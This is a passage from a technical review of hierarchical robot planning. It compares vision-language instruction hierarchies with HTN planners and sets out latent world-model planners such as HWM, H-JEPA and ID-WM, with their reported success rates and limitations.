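| Improved hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

In the improved hierarchy, the VLM reasoned before answering, used lessons from earlier attempts, and wrote a new instruction when a checker reported that the last one was complete. It also received a text description of the scene. In simulation, this description included the simulator's record of which objects were touching, but the real robot had to rely on its cameras.

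A larger VLM made little difference, but the VLA's ability to follow varied instructions was crucial. In a test with different models, fine-tuning the VLA on a single instruction cut the success rate from 73 to 32 per cent.

This arrangement resembles an HTN because it breaks a large task into smaller ones until each can be executed. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes Hi Robot, a system that divides the request "make me a sandwich" into opening the bread bag, picking up two slices and placing cheese between them. A person could write the same steps as an HTN method.

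An HTN planner, however, can find a dead end and try another method before the robot moves. Instructions in words have no listed preconditions or effects, so a program cannot check in the same way whether the third instruction will be possible after the first two. A problem appears only after the robot has opened the bag. The VLM can also write any sentence, so a person cannot rule out an unwanted plan by leaving out a method. There is also no proof, like the one for UMCP, that the VLM will find a plan if one exists.

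The hierarchy also does not guarantee that the VLA can carry out an instruction. Chen and colleagues extend the downward refinement property to actions with uncertain outcomes. In their version, every high-level solution must have a low-level counterpart in which each movement either leaves the high-level state unchanged or leads to one of the predicted next states. A robot that follows natural-language instructions has no defined set of high-level states, so this property cannot be tested.

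An HTN planner's guarantees hold only if its facts and operators are correct. A VLM that gets a new picture after every instruction can respond to events that an HTN's author did not foresee. In Hu and colleagues' real-robot test, for example, the system recovered after misplacing a piece of fruit. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the high-level model can also use extra computation to choose a subtask before giving an instruction.

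Words can also be too vague for a robot. "Put the cup on the shelf" does not specify where on the shelf. *ForeAct* (2026) adds a generated picture of how the scene should look after the next step. Across 11 real tasks, a VLA succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time on its own, 57.1 per cent with subtasks in words and 87.4 per cent with the pictures as well. Other planners use learned vectors as subgoals instead of words or pictures.

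### Search or perception as the bottleneck

Azirar and colleagues conclude that current VLMs already read facts very well and that the main bottleneck is the lack of systematic search. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people and traced 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). An AI judge assigned the causes, and a second one chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases.

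The 73 per cent is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. More than half of the questions include a picture, and few require a long search. Perception could therefore cause most of the errors on this test even if poor search is the larger problem in planning.

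SYMBOLIZER's tests favour the opposite conclusion. Many of the pictures show a few brightly coloured blocks or disks, the prompt contains worked examples, and the solutions can take many moves. Azirar and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list of facts and falls when facts are missing or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored at least 0.97 on every set of block pictures, but only 0.70 in a kitchen with smaller objects that are harder to tell apart. SYMBOLIZER's planning success rate there was 60 per cent.

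The two findings are consistent if search is the first obstacle and perception the next. VLMs that wrote whole plans did much worse than a search program using facts from a VLM. After Azirar and colleagues added search, they attributed the remaining failures on ViPlan to misread facts.

More reasoning does little to correct such misreadings. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four questions in a related set correctly on all four attempts. When they raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, this score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. Hu and colleagues' robots did better, however, when the simulator supplied accurate information about which objects were touching.

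Researchers can separate the two problems by running a system once with the facts it reads and once with the true facts, as Kase and colleagues did in their kitchen. The robot put away the spam in 90 per cent of trials with the facts it read and 95 per cent with the true facts. For the sugar, the figures were 85 and 80 per cent. Misread facts therefore had little effect in a kitchen for which the network had been specially trained, and the remaining failures came mostly from the robot's movements.

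## Hierarchical planning in learned vector spaces, without symbols

Some recent planners work with vectors that a neural network computes from each picture, without turning the picture into facts or sentences. The networks learn from recordings of a robot or simulated agent, which contain pictures and actions but no labels for objects, relations or tasks. Several of these planners have two or more levels, so they plan hierarchically from images without predicates.

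### Planning by comparing vectors

A latent world model has two parts. The encoder *E* turns a picture *s* into a vector *z* = *E*(*s*), a point in the latent space. The predictor *F* takes a vector and an action and estimates the vector of the next picture. To predict several steps ahead, the program feeds each predicted vector back into *F*.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gives the basic planning rule. The planner encodes the current picture as *z*₁ and a picture of the goal as *z*_g. It then looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₕ that minimise

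‖*F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₕ; *z*₁) − *z*_g‖₁,

where *F*(…) is the predicted vector after the last action and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries.

Robot actions are usually continuous, so the planner cannot try them all. A common solution is the cross-entropy method. The planner draws random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best few and draws the next batch near them. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the single-level planner for a robot arm ran 15 rounds, drawing 2,400 six-step sequences in each and keeping the best 20. The robot then carried out the first action, took a new picture and planned again.

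### Why one level gets stuck

This method works for simple movements such as reaching for an object, but it fails when the robot first has to move away from the goal. In the box example, driving out of Room 2 to fetch the box makes a ceiling camera's picture less like the goal picture, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead will probably keep the robot where it is.

Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. In Push-T, a standard test in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, each action consists of two numbers, so the planner must choose 150 numbers for a plan of 75 time steps.

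One experiment in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* shows that the search can be the main problem even when the predictions are good enough. A single-level planner never picked up an object and put it in the place shown in the goal picture. When the researchers added a subgoal, a picture of the point where the arm should grasp the object, the same planner and predictor succeeded in 80 per cent of trials.

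A program cannot find good subgoals just by taking points on a straight line between the start and goal vectors. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports poor results from this method, even though a network could work out almost perfectly which action connected two consecutive vectors. A point halfway between two valid vectors may not correspond to any situation the robot can reach.

### A stack of predictors

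In 2022 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, proposed that a program learn the levels of a hierarchy along with the predictions. He noted that most existing approaches to hierarchical planning needed a predefined vocabulary of intermediate actions, and argued that the program should learn this vocabulary too.

The building block is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the vector of a future picture instead of its pixels, so it can leave out details that do not matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what other cars will do but not the position of every leaf on roadside trees.

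*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on LeCun's ideas, explains how to stack these models. The first level makes short-term predictions from detailed vectors. The second takes those vectors as input and makes longer-term predictions with less detail. In planning, the higher level's actions are conditions that the lower level must satisfy, much like the subgoals in ABSTRIPS.

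Accurate predictions would be trivial if the encoder gave every picture the same vector, just as they would be if STRIPS-WM gave every picture the same code. The lecture notes describe additional training terms that prevent this by forcing the vectors to vary and to carry information about the pictures.

LeCun proposed a design without a working system. Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the same year, already used a hierarchy learned from pixels. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes Director's lower level as a policy trained to reach the goals that the higher level sets. Director trains on rewards, so it learns for particular tasks, as many systems with options do. The newer planners learn only to predict, and they receive a goal image for each new task.

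### HWM: two timescales in one space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) presents a method called HWM, which has one encoder and two predictors. The low-level predictor *F*⁽¹⁾ predicts the result of a single action, and the high-level predictor *F*⁽²⁾ predicts the result of a longer stretch of behaviour.

To train the high-level predictor *F*⁽²⁾, the program picks several moments from a recording as waypoints. For the robot arm, it picks three within four seconds. Another network, the action encoder, compresses all the actions between two waypoints into a short vector *l*, called a macro-action. *F*⁽²⁾ learns to estimate the vector at the next waypoint from the earlier waypoints and macro-actions.

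Planning then works from the top down:

1. The high-level planner chooses macro-actions *l*₁, …, *l*_H that minimise ‖*z*_g − *F*⁽²⁾(*l*₁, …, *l*_H; *z*₁)‖₁.
2. The predicted vector after the first macro-action, *z̃*₁ = *F*⁽²⁾(*l*₁; *z*₁), becomes the subgoal.
3. The low-level planner chooses actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₕ that minimise ‖*z̃*₁ − *F*⁽¹⁾(*a*₁, …, *a*ₕ; *z*₁)‖₁.
4. The robot carries out the first of these actions, takes a new picture and starts again.

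In the box example, one macro-action could take the robot into Room 1 and a second could bring it back with the box. The high-level planner compares only the end of this plan with the goal, so the first subgoal can look less like the goal than the starting picture does. The low-level planner only has to get the robot into Room 1.

The longer steps also reduce accumulated error. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model for the robot arm needs up to 16 steps and the high-level model needs one. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model beyond about 1.5 seconds.

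The size of the macro-actions matters too. With fewer than four numbers per macro-action, the high-level planner for the robot arm often produced invalid plans. With many more, its plans were valid, but the low-level planner could not always reach the subgoals. Symbolic hierarchies without the downward refinement property have a similar problem.

### Tests on a robot arm

The researchers trained HWM on about 130 hours of existing robot recordings and tested it on a Franka arm in a setting it had not seen. The arm had to move a cup or a box to a new place, or open and close drawers. The planner received one goal image and the gripper's position in that image.

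The single-level planner used the same low-level model as HWM. The researchers also tested three vision-language-action models, one of which takes a goal picture instead of an instruction:

| System | Goal given as | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level planner | Picture | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM | Picture | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | Picture | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | Not tested |
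| π0.5-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | Not tested |

Each planner had 50 trials per object, five for each of ten arrangements, and 35 trials with the drawers, five for each of seven tasks. HWM's 95 per cent confidence interval for the cup runs from 55 to 82 per cent, but this assumes that the trials were independent, and they were far from independent. The single-level planner got the same result in all five attempts at every arrangement and drawer task, and HWM did so in 21 of the 27. The cup result is therefore closer to a success in about seven of ten arrangements than to 35 separate successes. Even so, the hierarchy clearly helped, because the single-level planner never moved either object to its goal.

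The comparison with the language-directed models is less clear. HWM did about as well as π0.5-DROID on the cup and better on the box, with about 77 times less training data. But the two π models had an additional camera on the wrist and received their goals in words. When the researchers asked one to put the cup on the table, it put the cup back where it had been, because that surface was also a table. They eventually marked the target with a plate and asked the model to put the cup on it. The π models have no drawer results because the robot had broken the drawer during the tests of Octo.

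### Pushing a block and crossing a maze

The researchers also added the second level to two other latent world models, one for Push-T and one for mazes. The maze model trained on 25 layouts, and the tests used 20 new ones. The distances in the maze are numbers of grid cells along the shortest path:

| Task | Single-level planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 time steps away | 84% | 89% |
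| Push-T, 50 time steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 time steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, distance 5–8 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, distance 9–12 | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, distance 13–16 | 44% | 83% |

The hierarchy helps most when the goal is far away, as we would expect from the argument about search and prediction errors. Size alone does not explain the improvement, although HWM's two models have more parameters than the single-level model. On the longest Push-T tasks, a single-level model with slightly more parameters than HWM succeeded only 15 per cent of the time.

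HWM's advantage on the hardest mazes may be smaller than the 39 percentage points in the table. In the paper's separate comparison of model sizes, the single-level planner solved 63 per cent of these mazes instead of 44, which would reduce the advantage to 20 points.

### H-JEPA: a separate space for each level

Both levels of HWM use the same vectors, so a subgoal still specifies every detail that the encoder records. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, comes closer to LeCun's proposal because each level has its own latent space. The second-level encoder turns a first-level vector into a more abstract one, *z*⁽²⁾ = *E*⁽²⁾(*z*⁽¹⁾), and higher levels work the same way. In the simulated tests, each level's steps were twice as long as those of the level below.

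The separate spaces change how the lower level tests for success. If *ẑ*⁽²⁾ is the subgoal from the second level and *ẑ*⁽¹⁾ is the result that the first level predicts, the first-level planner minimises

‖*E*⁽²⁾(*ẑ*⁽¹⁾) − *ẑ*⁽²⁾‖².

It passes its prediction through the second-level encoder before comparing, so any detailed state with the right abstract vector is acceptable. Similarly, a coarse ABSTRIPS plan does not specify where in a room the robot stands.

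Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover particular facts from each level's vectors, to find out what each level kept. In Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the information about its legs. In another environment, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the position of a dot that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. The legs and the dot change quickly and are hard to predict far ahead, so training favours discarding information about them.

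This happened only in environments where some things changed at least three times as fast as others. In the block-pushing and object-lifting tasks, everything changed at a similar rate, and the higher levels discarded little.

ABSTRIPS postpones conditions that are easy to achieve, while H-JEPA tends to drop details that are hard to predict. If people keep opening and closing a door at random, a higher level of H-JEPA would probably leave out whether the door is open, even if the robot's route depends on it.

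### How many levels help

Zhang and colleagues tested one to four levels on 50 tasks in each of four simulated environments, and averaged the success rates over three training runs:

| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with a moving dot | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Lifting a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
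| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

On AntMaze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a version of HWM with the same number of levels. The more abstract vectors give a better measure of distance to the goal, but this explains only part of the gain. A single-level planner that used the higher-level distances without subgoals succeeded at most 31 per cent of the time.

In AntMaze, the planner receives measurements of the robot's joints as well as pictures, and the maze floor is colour-coded so that a picture reveals where the robot is. Shakey's builders also arranged their rooms to suit the camera.

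On the Push-T task, adding levels can make planning worse. A level that predicts further ahead needs longer recordings to learn from. One training sample for the three-level model spans 61 time steps, compared with 16 for the single-level model, and the recordings average 125. The three-level model therefore had 58 per cent as many samples as the single-level model, and the four-level model had 14 per cent. Zhang and colleagues consider this shortage of samples the likely cause.

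### Real scenes and the background problem

The simulated environments have a fixed camera and background. DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms, has different rooms, lighting and objects in every recording. When Zhang and colleagues trained their single-level model on DROID, its plans were no better than not moving. The background is easy to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording, so the encoder kept information about which room the robot was in and lost information about the robot.

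To prevent this, they added an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a network to predict the action from the vectors before and after it. The encoder then has to keep information about whatever the action changed. STRIPS-WM uses a similar training task. The inverse-dynamics loss requires recordings that include the robot's actions, so ordinary video is not enough.

With this loss, two-level H-JEPA produced better plans than the single-level model and used less computation. No robot carried out the plans. Instead, Zhang and colleagues scored them by comparing the gripper's planned path with the path a human operator had taken in 16 recordings. They also checked this score in the simulated cube task, where they could observe the outcome. Plans with very low scores never succeeded, but most plans with higher scores failed too. The DROID result therefore suggests that the second level helps, but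 does not show how often a real robot would complete the task.

### ID-WM: proposing only reachable states

A planner that tries thousands of macro-actions may find one for which the predictor is badly wrong. The plan then depends on a jump that is impossible in reality, such as the robot passing through a wall. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, call such jumps "wormholes". They designed their system, ID-WM, with a different kind of high level to prevent them.

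The high level of ID-WM is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data. It takes the current state and a noise vector and produces a state that the agent could reach within a fixed time, which is 25 time steps in the experiments. Changing the noise changes the resulting state, for example by moving the block further left or turning it clockwise. The planner can treat the noise vector as a macro-action because the same noise always gives the same result from the same current state. It searches for a sequence of five noise vectors that leads close to the goal. A penalty on unusually large values keeps these vectors similar to the noise the network trained on.

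The high-level model learns only which states are within reach, without receiving the robot's actions. A low-level world model then searches for the actions that lead from one state to the next.

Zhou and colleagues compared ID-WM with HWM and a single-level planner on Push-T from pictures:

| Goal | Single-level planner | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 time steps away | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 time steps away | 16% | 46% | 60% |
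| 75 time steps away | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

HWM's figures at 50 and 75 time steps are much lower than the 78 and 61 per cent reported in its own paper. The single-level planner also did worse at these two distances, so the test conditions probably differed. The HWM paper used separate planner settings for each distance, while ID-WM used the same settings throughout. It is therefore uncertain which method is better. In both comparisons, two levels beat one when the goal is far away.

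ID-WM did much better when it received measurements instead of pictures, reaching random goals in at least 77 per cent of trials. Its search is slower than that of ordinary world models because it has to run the diffusion model for every candidate.

### How the parts correspond to a symbolic planner

| Symbolic planner | Latent planner | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, and a program that reads them from a picture | Encoder | The vector has no object names, and its entries need not have separate meanings |
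| Operators | Predictor | It estimates the whole next vector and has no separate preconditions |
| Goal facts and a heuristic | Distance to the goal vector | One number serves as both the goal test and the estimate of remaining work |
| Compound tasks | Macro-actions | No methods specify how to carry them out |
| The coarse levels of ABSTRIPS | The higher latent spaces of H-JEPA | Training determines which details to drop |

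A predictor returns a vector for any action, including an impossible one. If the robot drives at a closed door, a good predictor should return a vector that represents the robot still on the same side of the door. A bad one may return a vector that represents it in the next room, and the planner has no list of preconditions to rule this out.

Macro-actions resemble compound tasks because each stands for many smaller actions. But an HTN method also restricts how the planner may carry out a task, while a latent subgoal specifies only the result, so the low-level planner may use any actions that reach it. In this respect, HWM and H-JEPA are closer to ABSTRIPS than to SHOP2.

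### What latent planners give up

A person can read `GoThru(door1, room2, room1)` and notice that it uses the wrong door. A latent plan is a list of vectors, which a person cannot check this way. HWM and H-JEPA train separate decoders to turn these vectors into pictures, but the planners do not use the pictures. The pictures can be blurred, and they may show that a subgoal is wrong without showing which part of the model to correct.

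Goals are also less flexible. HWM, H-JEPA and ID-WM all need a picture of the finished task, and Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FF-JEPA* that such a picture is not always available. In their system, a high-level model predicts the next subgoal from the current state. H-JEPA's abstract levels can ignore some details of the goal picture, such as the position of a robot's legs, but training determines which ones. A user cannot ask for a single fact such as `InRoom(box1, room2)`, or for every box to be in Room 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting the higher-level vectors to language so that people could state goals in words.

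The latent planners also lack guarantees like those of UMCP, the HTN planner that will find a plan if one exists. The cross-entropy method stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns the best sequence it found, even if it does not reach the goal. If the only door is locked, the planner cannot report that the task is impossible.

Hidden objects remain a problem as well, because H-JEPA plans from the current picture and the goal picture, without a memory of earlier ones.

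### What people still choose

People still design the hierarchy for these planners, even though they don't write predicates or methods. They choose the number of levels, and the best number varies by task. Three levels worked best in AntMaze and two in Push-T.

They also choose how much time each high-level step covers. On the hardest mazes, HWM succeeded 50 per cent of the time when a high-level step covered 6 time steps and 78 per cent when it covered 12. H-JEPA used fixed ratios between its levels, two in the simulations and three on DROID.

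The training data can matter just as much. In a separate AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of H-JEPA on different recordings. When the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks, the planner succeeded 67 per cent of the time. When they swapped the recordings, it succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

Fixed time steps can also divide a task in awkward places. Walking to a door may take three seconds or thirty, so a subgoal every four seconds will rarely fall exactly at the door. Zhang and colleagues propose training the upper levels on segments of varying length, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests choosing the waypoints with methods that discover skills or subgoals. A program would then have to decide where one step of a high-level plan ends and the next begins, which is an unsolved problem in research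 on options.
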